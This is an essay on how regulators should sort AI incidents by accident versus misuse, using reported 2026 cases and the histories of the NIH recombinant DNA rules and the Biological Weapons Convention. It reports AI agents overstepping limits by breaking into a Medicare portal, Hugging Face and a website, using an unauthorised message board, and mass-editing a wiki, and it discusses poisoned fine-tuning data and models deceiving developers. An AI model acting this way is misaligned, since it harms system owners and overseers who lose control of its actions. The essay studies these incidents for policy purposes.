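In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) objected that the word "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable when the risk was obvious and developers didn't take it seriously enough. ("X-risk" means existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction.) In his view, calling such a disaster an accident absolves the people who built the technology, although they should have known better and some almost certainly did. He also held that a known side effect is not an accident.

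Rohin Shah, who later led Google DeepMind's work on sorting risks by who has bad intent, replied to Krueger that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" is the word that suggests nobody in particular was at fault. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, also replied that President Carter's commission on the "accident" at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, assigned plenty of blame in its report.

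Krueger thought Shah had a good point, but he worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers just need to be more careful, when their incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

Byrnes wanted to keep a distinction between outcomes that an AI system's designers intended and those they didn't, partly because newcomers tend to assume any talk of AI catastrophe is about villains. But he agreed that accident and misuse are a poor pair of categories for the very worst outcomes. For example, two countries might each tell an AI system to win a war, and the two systems might together kill everyone, which Byrnes would call neither an accident nor misuse.

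On the word itself, Shah and Byrnes have the better argument. Harm that nobody intended can still be somebody's fault. But Krueger's complaint does matter for the powers an accident agency would need. A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists five degrees of fault in law:

- intent
- oblique intent, where someone knows the harm will follow but isn't aiming at it
- recklessness, where someone knows the harm might follow
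- negligence, where someone should have known
- accident, where nobody could have expected them to know

Two agencies would have to divide this scale somewhere. If the misuse agency handled only deliberate harm, the accident agency would handle everything from bad luck to recklessness, and it would need the power to punish reckless companies. People might then hide their mistakes from it, as the FAA feared pilots would.

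### The Medicare breach

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal. The case is a good test of the intent rule because the government has released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the break-in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct what happened.

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

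OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability", using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later, during a daily sweep of the inbox. The news reached the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email was sent.

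Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying that its models had taken "actions we did not intend". The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that the company later apologised and announced an Australian task force to ward off future attacks. Because OpenAI said it did not intend the models' actions, the breach was an accident under the intent rule. Dana McKay, a computing academic at RMIT, told Information Age that calling the agent "misaligned" was a bit disingenuous, because the models are programmed to overcome obstacles.

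With separate institutions, OpenAI would have told the accident agency, since it knew that the intruder was its own agent. But if Services Australia had noticed the break-in in June, it would have called the misuse agency, because it could have seen only an intruder. The accident agency would have investigated why the agent kept looking for a way in, and might never have asked whether a criminal had already used the same security flaw in the portal.

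A single institution would receive both reports and could connect them. Under the two-division design, a shared emergency team would take the call. The accident division would then study the agent while the misuse division looked for other intruders.

OpenAI caused most of the delay, and none of the three designs would have made the company act faster. OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach, and the Prime Minister's office heard about the breach on day 92. A legal deadline would have helped more than any reorganisation of government, although a proper reporting office could have saved about another week.

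### Influence campaigns, poisoned data and a careless tester

The intent rule works best when a company catches people using its model for an obviously hostile purpose. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America. The Iranians invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished under their names.

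ChatGPT did what these users asked, so there was no malfunction to investigate. All three designs would give the case to people who study hostile states. Even here, an investigator who started with the locals who staffed the Russian centre would have found no bad intent, because they apparently didn't know whom they were working for.

Poisoned training data is much harder to classify because the attack looks like a malfunction. An attacker plants misleading examples in a developer's training data, and the model later misbehaves. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke and colleagues (2026) found that data with little effect by itself can still contribute to hidden bad behaviour in small models.

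Suppose an attacker poisons the training data of a pharmacy's AI assistant, which then starts recommending the wrong dose of one drug. The pharmacy would report a fault to the accident agency, whose engineers might retrain the model and close the case, leaving the attacker free to poison another company's data. A single institution could make the same mistake if it gave the case to an engineer who never considered sabotage. Dividing that institution into accident and misuse divisions would help only if its procedures required someone from the misuse division to look at unexplained faults.

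In the last case, the operator was careless but had no harmful aim. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, misconfigured a test environment, which allowed an OpenAI model to reach the internet and break into a real website. OpenAI described the site's weakness as basic and said the model had not needed a sophisticated escape. Irregular paused the tests and found no effects beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still going on. It also disclosed related incidents in the same environment involving other developers' models.

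This incident belongs with an accident agency, but the website's owner would see a break-in and probably call the police or the misuse agency. If each developer also reported only its own model's part, perhaps nobody would notice that all the incidents came from one faulty test environment.

The table assumes that whoever discovers an incident reports it according to how it looks at the time.

| Case | Design | Who hears first | Who investigates | What they could miss |
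|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare breach | Separate institutions | Accident agency from OpenAI, or misuse agency from Services Australia | Whichever agency hears first | Criminals who used the same hole |
| | Single institution | Its incident office | One team | Facts that OpenAI withholds for fear of a fine |
| | Two divisions | Shared emergency team | Accident division, with help from the misuse division | Other intruders, if nobody asks for that help |
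| Influence campaigns | Separate institutions | Misuse agency | Misuse agency | Weak safeguards that a safety engineer would notice |
| | Single institution | Its incident office | Specialists in hostile states, if it employs any | The wider network, if most of the staff are engineers |
| | Two divisions | Misuse division | Misuse division | Weak safeguards, if it doesn't consult the accident division |
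| Poisoned data | Separate institutions | Accident agency | Accident agency | The attacker and other victims |
| | Single institution | Its incident office | Engineers, with security staff if anyone suspects sabotage | The attacker, if nobody suspects sabotage |
| | Two divisions | Shared emergency team | Accident division, then misuse division | The attacker, if the handover comes too late |
| Careless tester | Separate institutions | Accident agency from the tester, or misuse agency from the website's owner | Possibly both | The common cause of several incidents |
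| | Single institution | Its incident office | One team | Mistakes that testers hide for fear of a fine |
| | Two divisions | Shared emergency team | Accident division | Commercial pressure behind the mistake |

Separate institutions do worst in this comparison, mainly because three of the four incidents either look different to different people or appear to be something they aren't. The two-division design does better in theory, but it depends on people handing over cases when they should.

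### When the first response is due

The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, shows how little anyone may know about intent at first. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026 and, as *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* notes, had reported it to law enforcement. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's security monitoring flagged unusual activity on its own network on 19 July. Investigators traced the activity to OpenAI's agents and connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

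For at least four days, then, the victim had good reason to think it was dealing with criminals, much longer than the 24 hours California allows for its most urgent reports. And this was a fairly easy case, because OpenAI had records of its agents' actions and written reasoning. If someone had run a downloaded model on a private computer, investigators might never have learned what that person asked it to do.

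OpenAI also had trouble connecting the evidence inside the company. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and accessing the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, which the security staff treated as a security problem. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and OpenAI resumed its tests. The leaders of that response didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Within days, the agents had gained access to Hugging Face's systems.

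OpenAI's staff didn't connect the clues in time, even though they worked for one company. Two agencies would find it even harder to share such clues, so this case is some of the best evidence against separate institutions. It also suggests that a single institution could miss the connection.

How a company classifies an incident can also determine whether the public hears of it. In another case, OpenAI's agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company did not disclose the edits because it considered them misalignment, similar to examples it had already shared. It handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and went public the day after it discovered its role. The much greater harm to Hugging Face explains some of the difference, but OpenAI also said it had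 historically treated misalignment as a research question to discuss in publications.

The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the wiki case does not fit cleanly into the European code's reporting rules for security breaches and serious harm. On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of concerning behaviour. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI still decides what to report.

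Some AI incidents have no intent behind them. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer, told Information Age that an AI agent has no legal personality and so can't have intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove the fault of the person or company that deployed it, which is very difficult if the agent did something they neither ordered nor foresaw.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that plans a crime and hires people through online job platforms to carry it out. These people might not know they are taking part in a crime, so it is unclear who, if anyone, would be responsible. If no user had asked for the crime either, the intent rule would class it as an accident, even if it were a bank robbery.

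### Sorting by effect first

A better rule would sort incidents first by what happened. A computer break-in would go to network specialists, an injury to product safety specialists, and a batch of forged documents to specialists in foreign interference. Investigators would look into intent after stopping the harm, then bring in other specialists or hand over the case. California's law and the European code already define many incidents by their effects.

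This rule would have worked well for the Medicare and Hugging Face cases and for the careless tester, because the victim and the developer could both see a break-in and would have called the same office. Services Australia has also faced deliberate attacks. The AI Incident Database lists a 2025 phishing campaign, apparently enhanced by AI, in which attackers impersonated the agency to run a welfare scam. The agency's staff shouldn't have to work out an intruder's motives before knowing whom to call. The Russian and Iranian campaigns would still go to the same specialists.

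Poisoned data would still be a problem because its visible effect is a faulty model, so the case would start with engineers, as it would under the intent rule. The second step would improve on that rule if the rules barred anyone from closing an unexplained case without checking for sabotage.

Some important incidents have hardly any effect. When OpenAI's staff saw the unauthorised message board in May, it hadn't yet hurt anyone outside the company. A regulator would therefore need a separate category for warning signs, including models that deceive their developers.

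People can also misjudge effects. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, describes breaches at Hugging Face and another company but states that no direct harm had occurred. A breach of private systems surely harms their owner. An official who used the same narrow definition of harm could give a serious case low priority.

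Sorting incidents by effect could also split one model's failures among many offices. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reports that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three other organisations' systems. If one victim were a hospital and another a bank, the health and financial regulators might each see only one odd incident. A shared register of incidents, searchable by model and developer, would make the pattern easier to spot. It could also help investigators find structural causes, such as several companies skipping the same precaution to save time.

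Investigators would still need to establish intent where possible, because retraining a model does not catch the person who poisoned its data. But the rules should let them record intent as unknown, because forcing a guess would permanently misclassify some cases.

Australia may adopt parts of this approach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies that fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. An incident would trigger that duty regardless of anyone's intent. A government review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose models cause harm they took no reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would then have to prove carelessness rather than intent to harm, which would answer much of Krueger's objection.

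A country could sort incidents by effect and still have two separate agencies. But the agencies would need a joint office to receive reports and respond to emergencies, with staff who understood both accidents and attacks. The result would be very close to one regulator with two divisions, except that no single director could settle disputes.

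## The NIH Guidelines as rules written for accidents

The NIH Guidelines have governed genetic engineering at American universities for fifty years, while other rules have covered deliberate misuse. Their history shows how a regulator benefits from concentrating on accidents and what it can miss by doing so.

### Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, and some scientists feared it might cause cancer in people. Berg dropped the experiment after a colleague telephoned to question it, but by 1973 other researchers had spliced genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, as the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* recounts. DNA that scientists join from different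 sources is called recombinant DNA.

In July 1974 Berg and other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments until someone had assessed the dangers. They also asked NIH to write guidelines and called for an international conference, which met in February 1975 at Asilomar, California. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants, including 21 journalists. The participants agreed that most of the research should go ahead, with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated danger.

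The programme had a session on ethical and legal concerns but deliberately had none on weapons. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) quotes the opening remarks of David Baltimore, one of the organisers. Baltimore called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" and then said that the meeting was not designed to deal with that question.

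One of the conference's own working groups disagreed, writing on the eve of the meeting that military uses were perhaps the greatest danger and that a treaty should ban them. The organisers left this out of the closing statement. Asked why, Baltimore said that participants were split, and that some saw the matter as a philosophical question about freedom of inquiry. The conference adopted a compromise offered by Berg, which said that some experiments should not be done with the containment then available but didn't mention weapons.

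The organisers' motives are less certain. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) says they feared an alarmist reaction and used the Biological Weapons Convention, which countries had begun signing in 1972, as a pretext. But Cobb found that Baltimore learned only after the meeting, from an official at the US arms control agency, that the treaty covered new kinds of biological weapon. Cobb worked from the organisers' correspondence, so the treaty probably became the justification later. A critic quoted in *Spineless again*, a newsletter from the campaign group Biosafety Now, says the organisers wanted to support a decision to have NIH run voluntary controls, and debates about military and industrial uses would have got in the way.

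Whatever the motive, a narrow agenda made agreement easier. A participant writing in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) reports that the consensus at a reunion 25 years later was that the conference had succeeded only because the organisers had narrowed the questions. The scientists agreed about airflow and protective cabinets, but could not agree about weapons in four days.

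NIH issued the Guidelines in June 1976 with the stated aim of protecting laboratory workers, the public and the environment from infection. It also discussed misuse, in a section of its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) headed "Possible deliberate misuse". In 1982 the committee that advised NIH on the Guidelines considered adding a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons. It voted against the ban because it thought the treaty already covered such work (Johnson, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, 1982).

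### How the Guidelines work

The Guidelines match precautions to the danger an organism poses, and scientists sort organisms into four risk groups. According to the Congressional Research Service, organisms in group 1 don't make healthy adults ill. Those in group 2 cause disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat. Those in group 3 can cause serious or fatal disease, though treatments may exist. There is usually no treatment for disease caused by organisms in group 4.

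Laboratories have four biosafety levels, each with stricter precautions than the one below. At level 1, people work on an open bench, and at level 4 they use sealed cabinets or wear protective suits. An organism's risk group is only a starting point for choosing the level, because a change to the organism or a procedure that creates a spray can call for a higher one.

The first Guidelines also required "biological containment", which meant using organisms that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. For some experiments, researchers had to use a strain of *E. coli* so weak that only one bacterium in 100 million would survive an escape.

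Each institution must have a biosafety committee to review the work. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that the committee needs at least five members, two of whom must come from outside the institution and represent the local community. Accidents must be reported to NIH as well as to the committee. Under NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, an institution has 30 days to report a significant problem, violation or illness. It must report immediately if someone working at biosafety level 2 has clearly been exposed to an organism, or if someone working at level 3 or 4 may have been.

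NIH enforces all this through its grants, which it can withhold from an institution that breaks the rules.

Suppose a researcher at a university with NIH grants wants to watch *Salmonella* bacteria enter mouse cells, and plans to give the bacteria a gene that makes them glow green. *Salmonella* is in risk group 2, and she has no reason to think the gene will make the bacteria more harmful, so she proposes to work at level 2. She sends the biosafety committee a description of the organism, the gene, the procedures and the precautions.

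The university's biosafety officer visits the laboratory to check that the protective cabinet works. The committee asks the researcher what training her staff have had and what they will do if someone is pricked by a needle. One member wants plastic tubes instead of glass, because broken glass can cut through gloves. The researcher agrees. She can begin only after the committee approves the project and the university posts the minutes of the meeting online.

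Her experiment would probably have been exempt if she had used K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. If the new gene had made *Salmonella* resistant to an important antibiotic, she might have needed permission from NIH as well.

The Guidelines do not require the committee to ask whether she, or anyone else with a key, might steal the bacteria. *Salmonella* isn't on the select agent list, so she doesn't need a federal background check, even though the Rajneeshee sect used it as a weapon. The review is a sensible way to prevent infections, but it depends on everyone in the laboratory wanting to prevent them.

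### Relaxing the rules

The first Guidelines were too strict. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director who issued them, admitted that within six months they clearly needed revision. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he blamed this partly on the molecular biologists who wrote them, because they had taken too little advice from experts on infection, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic.

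NIH said in the first Guidelines that it would revise them often, but it set out no procedure for doing so. It had wanted to avoid the slow, formal procedures of regulatory agencies, which might have kept it from responding to new evidence in time. Instead, the rules hardly changed for two and a half years while opponents of the research argued about due process.

Evidence that the hazard was low came quickly. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. In December 1978 NIH lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted the safest. It also let anyone propose further changes, which NIH would publish at least 30 days before the advisory committee met to debate them in public. After that, NIH revised the Guidelines about every three months, according to Talbot's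 *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

About 80% of recombinant DNA studies used the K-12 strain, so the rules for K-12 applied to most of the research. In January 1980 NIH lowered the containment required for many of these studies and let researchers notify their local committee instead of NIH. In July 1981 it exempted work with K-12 from the Guidelines.

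Baltimore and another scientist, Allan Campbell, wanted to go further and make the Guidelines a voluntary code with no penalties. In February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for an alternative that kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. Not every later change loosened the rules. In NIH (2024), the agency added requirements for research on gene drives, which can spread a genetic change through a wild population.

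Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that after millions of experiments nobody had documented any harm to public health from recombinant DNA. The original fears were probably wrong. Precautions probably don't explain the lack of harm, because scientists went on using K-12 after NIH exempted it, and still nothing happened.

This is a good record for a regulator. NIH started with strict rules because it knew little, collected evidence, and relaxed the rules when the evidence was reassuring. It could do this in public because it was trying to prevent accidents, so there was no adversary to exploit its deliberations. A committee on bioweapons would have to keep much of its reasoning secret.

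The evidence also didn't cover misuse. As Cobb notes, the Soviet Union had started a secret programme to develop weapons with recombinant DNA even before Asilomar. Soviet scientists continued this work while American laboratories were building up their reassuring safety record. Stricter containment in American universities wouldn't have stopped them, so this was not a failure of the Guidelines. But a regulator that judged the whole technology by its accident record would have concluded that it was safe.

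### What the Guidelines leave out

In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, several of which would have extended the NIH rules to private companies. None passed, but some towns and states acted. Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to suspend their riskier experiments while a board of local residents studied the question. The board included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating oil business, and none of its members had known anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended letting the research continue under the NIH rules with a few additions, and the city agreed.

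Since 1980 private companies have been able to follow the Guidelines voluntarily. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, report that companies without NIH money have done so. But such a company would lose no grant if it refused, and reckless companies are the most likely to refuse.

The second gap arises because the Guidelines define their subject by a technique. They don't cover a laboratory that grows ordinary tuberculosis bacteria. If the laboratory adds a harmless gene to make the bacteria glow, the Guidelines apply, although the bacteria are no more dangerous. Most biosafety committees also review hazardous work that doesn't use the technique, but NIH doesn't require them to.

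Some scientists also objected to NIH regulating research that it funded. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought that paying for most of the research gave the agency an irreconcilable conflict of interest, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Supporters of a single biological agency make the same complaint today.

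Other rules, chiefly the select agent program for listed pathogens and federal reviews of dual-use research, partly cover deliberate misuse. An experiment can pass its biosafety review and still be subject to one of these rules. It can also fall into a gap between the rules, as the glowing *Salmonella* experiment did.

### The draft policy of 2026

In August 2026, after six regional meetings and more than 200 public comments, NIH published a draft Biosafety Policy that would replace the Guidelines. The table below lists the changes most relevant here, taken from NIH's comparison of the draft with the present rules (NIH, 2026).

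| Subject | Current Guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Work with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA | Biomedical laboratory work with biohazards that may threaten human health, including unmodified pathogens and toxins |
| Low-risk work | No delegated review | One committee member, or a few, can approve certain kinds of experiment |
| Lowering containment | NIH must approve | NIH must approve the first request for risk groups 3 and 4, and the local committee decides for group 2 |
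| Exposure at level 2 | Immediate report to NIH if the exposure is clear | Report to NIH if the person needs treatment specific to the organism |
| Access to incident reports | Through freedom of information requests | On the institution's public website |
| Genetically modified plants | Some experiments need committee approval | Not covered |

The draft would close the gap for ordinary tuberculosis. It would also apply to every institution that receives any NIH money, no matter who pays for the project. It still wouldn't cover private laboratories that receive none. NIH's *Biosafety Now Summary* (2026) reports that Biosafety Now had asked for a policy with the force of law that applied to everyone, but NIH can't provide that through conditions on grants.

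The rules would probably become lighter for the researcher with the glowing *Salmonella*. If the bacteria carried the new gene on a plasmid, a small loop of DNA separate from the main chromosome, a single committee member might be able to approve her project. If one of her students pricked a finger and needed only first aid, the university would record the accident and post the report but wouldn't have to send it to NIH. The university would have to notify NIH if a doctor prescribed antibiotics against *Salmonella*.

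This saves work, but NIH would receive fewer reports of near misses, and the others would be scattered across the websites of hundreds of institutions. CITI Program's *Draft NIH Biosafety Policy* notes that the draft also proposes a center to analyze incident data. That center could largely solve the problem by collecting minor reports as well as serious ones.

Publishing every report is harder to judge. It lets other laboratories and local people learn from accidents, but it may make staff less willing to admit them, which is why NASA keeps pilots' names out of its reports. It could also help a thief, because a series of reports about miscounted vials would show which laboratory was least likely to notice a theft. NIH already tells institutions to leave sensitive information out of incident reports, so a careful university could avoid this, but someone there would have to check each report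 for details that a thief could use.

Biosecurity is only a small part of the draft. The policy's purpose includes the "secure conduct" of research, and in its *Request for Comment* (2026), NIH mentions "addressing any biosecurity challenges" at the end of a question to the public about compliance and enforcement. NIH seems aware that it may need to deal with malicious actors but hasn't decided how.

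The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. Under the draft, the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version, so the Guidelines would remain in force until at least late April 2027.

### Biosafety levels for AI

Anthropic borrowed the idea of biosafety levels for AI. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. The levels covered both misuse and models that could act on their own, but Anthropic first applied level 3 because of misuse. In May 2025, it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it added filters to block such help and better protection against theft of the model's weights. The 2026 version of the policy also covers sabotage by the model and automated research.

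The most useful idea to borrow from laboratory biosafety is that a developer should have the right safeguards before it releases a model, just as a laboratory must have the right cabinets before it opens a vial. Deciding in advance what each level requires also makes it harder for a company to lower its standards when a competitor is about to release something. And a scale gives engineers, managers and regulators a common way to describe how dangerous a model is.

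The safeguards are less comparable. A well-maintained cabinet that contains *Salmonella* today will contain it next year, because the bacteria aren't looking for a way out. But a filter that blocks every known way of asking for a nerve agent may fail next week if someone finds a new one. A developer therefore has to keep attacking its own safeguards after assigning a level. The same applies if the model is misaligned, because it might look for weaknesses in its containment without human help.

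Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is roughly equivalent to biological containment. Both make the organism or model itself safer, instead of putting a barrier round it. The weakened *E. coli* protected people well against a spill, but a weapons programme could have used a different strain. A criminal can likewise choose a model that doesn't refuse, or remove the refusals from one whose weights are public.

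The hardest part to copy for AI is how NIH relaxed its rules. Years of harmless experiments with K-12 were good evidence that K-12 was harmless. A year in which nobody used a model to make a weapon would be much weaker evidence that its filters were unnecessary, because the filters might have prevented it. Before removing the filters, a developer would need to test what capable people could do with the model without them.

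## The Biological Weapons Convention as a treaty about hostile purpose

The NIH Guidelines cover accidents and leave weapons to other rules, above all the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention bans biological weapons but gives nobody the power to investigate a laboratory accident. This mattered in 1979, when an accident occurred at a Soviet military site. For about the next ten years, that accident was other countries' best evidence that a member was violating the convention.

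### A ban without a list

The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It now binds 189 countries, according to *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026). Article I forbids them to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, including protective ones such as testing vaccines. It also bans weapons and equipment designed to use these agents for hostile purposes.

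The Biological Weapons Convention contains no list of organisms. It allows a vaccine laboratory to keep anthrax but forbids an army to put the same anthrax in a bomb. Without a list to revise, the treaty has stayed up to date, because it covers organisms that nobody could make in 1972. The drawback is that an inspector who finds a tank of bacteria has to work out what the tank is for.

Inspectors can sometimes infer purpose from quantity. In the 1990s, UN inspectors in Iraq learned that the country had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, although its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. Iraq had no peaceful explanation and in 1995 admitted making biological weapons. But those inspectors had exceptional powers, which the Security Council had imposed on Iraq after its defeat in the Gulf War, whereas the convention has no inspectors.

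Article IV of the convention requires each member to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its own territory. The United States, for example, made them a federal crime in 1990. In 1986 the members agreed to send each other yearly declarations about their high-containment laboratories, defence research and unusual outbreaks of disease. Nobody checks the declarations or penalises a country that doesn't send one, and for most of the scheme's history fewer than half of the members sent one each year.

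An office in Geneva helps with this work. It opened in 2007 with three staff, and in 2022 the treaty's members agreed to add a fourth. The organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention has about 500 staff.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped into the air from Compound 19, a military microbiology site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Within days, people who lived or worked south of the compound began to fall ill and die. Officials vaccinated tens of thousands of residents, and the KGB took away hospital records.

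The most detailed account of the cause comes from Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet weapons programme who later moved to the United States. According to his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), a worker removed a clogged filter from an exhaust pipe and left a note, but his supervisor didn't record the removal in the logbook. The next shift started the machinery without a filter. Alibek was not there and heard the story from colleagues.

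Reports of the outbreak reached the West within months, and in March 1980 the American government asked for an explanation. Soviet officials replied that people had eaten meat from infected animals. This was a lie, but a believable one, because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock and people do catch it from meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak, but some Western scientists found the Soviet account plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons. Soviet doctors repeated the story on a visit to the United States in 1988.

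In May 1992 Boris Yeltsin, then president of Russia, told a newspaper that military work had caused the outbreak. He had led the Communist Party in the Sverdlovsk region when the outbreak happened. A month later Meselson arrived in the city with a team of American and Russian researchers.

Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) published their results in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. Without the hospital records, they had to reconstruct the outbreak from other evidence:

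1. They obtained a list of the dead that officials had drawn up to compensate families, and checked it against gravestones and hospital lists. They identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died.
2. They interviewed relatives and survivors to find out where each patient had lived and worked in early April.
3. They plotted these places on a map. Most lay in a narrow zone about four kilometres long, which ran from the military compound to the southern edge of the city.
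4. They looked for sick animals further out. Livestock had died of anthrax in villages along the same line, up to about 50 kilometres away.
5. They compared the line with wind records from the city's airport. The wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill.

People had fallen ill in a straight line downwind of a military base, which bad meat would not explain. Two local pathologists had also hidden notes and tissue from 42 autopsies, which suggested that the victims had inhaled anthrax.

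The team counted only people they could identify, so their figure of 66 deaths is a minimum. Alibek put the number at 105, and Manheim and Lewis's survey also gives more than 100.

### An accident that nobody could investigate

The outbreak was an accident, but it revealed a possible violation of the treaty. A country can legally keep small amounts of anthrax for vaccine research, but it would have trouble explaining why enough had blown out of a military building to kill people kilometres away. Other members could not get to Sverdlovsk to find out whether there had been a violation. Two of the procedures in the table below existed in 1979, and governments added the other two later.

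| Procedure | What it covers | Why it might not settle a case like Sverdlovsk |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation under Article V of the convention | Any problem with the treaty | The accused country can give whatever answer it likes |
| Complaint to the UN Security Council under Article VI | Any suspected breach | The accused country may have a veto, as the Soviet Union did |
| UN Secretary-General's investigations, since 1987 | Alleged use of chemical or biological weapons | Nobody attacked anyone |
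| World Health Organization rules, in force since 2007 | Unusual outbreaks, whatever the cause | Its experts need the country's permission to enter, and they do not judge whether it has broken an arms treaty |

The health rules are the most promising of the four because they do not depend on intent. A country has to report certain dangerous outbreaks within 24 hours of assessing them, even if it doesn't know where the germ came from. But a government that is hiding a weapons plant can also hide an outbreak, at least for a while.

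Nobody used the complaint procedure until 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. In the Security Council, only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The accusation was weak, but a permanent member would also veto an investigation into a sound accusation against itself.

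A proper investigation in 1979 would still not have proved what the army wanted the anthrax for. Meselson and his colleagues used graves and wind records to show that it had leaked from a military site, but such records can't establish its purpose. Evidence of that came from defectors and from Yeltsin's government. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's biological sites. They exchanged some visits to civilian sites, but the arrangement broke down before any foreign inspectors reached Compound 19.

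Even so, an investigation would have shown that the story about contaminated meat was false. The Soviet Union would then have had to explain the leak. Instead, it enlarged its weapons programme for another decade while foreign scientists argued over whether meat or leaked spores had caused the outbreak.

### The failure of the verification talks

In 1995 the treaty's members began negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections. The draft of 2001 ran to about 200 pages. Countries would have had to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, and a new organisation would have sent inspectors to a random selection of them. A member could also have asked for an investigation of a suspicious site, or of a place where people, animals or plants had been exposed to a germ in suspicious circumstances, as happened at Sverdlovsk.

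On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not accept the draft, even with changes. His main objections were that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose honest countries' defence research and their drug companies' trade secrets. Cheats would escape, he argued, because equipment for making vaccines can also make weapons, and a country could clean up before the inspectors arrived. The United States was also worried about its export controls, which some members wanted to weaken.

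Supporters of the protocol, including the European Union, replied that no inspection system catches everyone, but that declarations and visits together would make cheating harder, because a cheat would have to keep a false story consistent for years. As for secrets, inspectors already visited private chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the draft let a host cover sensitive equipment.

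The two American objections could both be true, even though the first was that inspections were too weak and the second that they were too intrusive. An honest company might reveal secrets to inspectors, while a weapons maker used the confidentiality rules to hide evidence. Strengthening those rules would have protected more secrets, but inspectors would have learned less about everyone.

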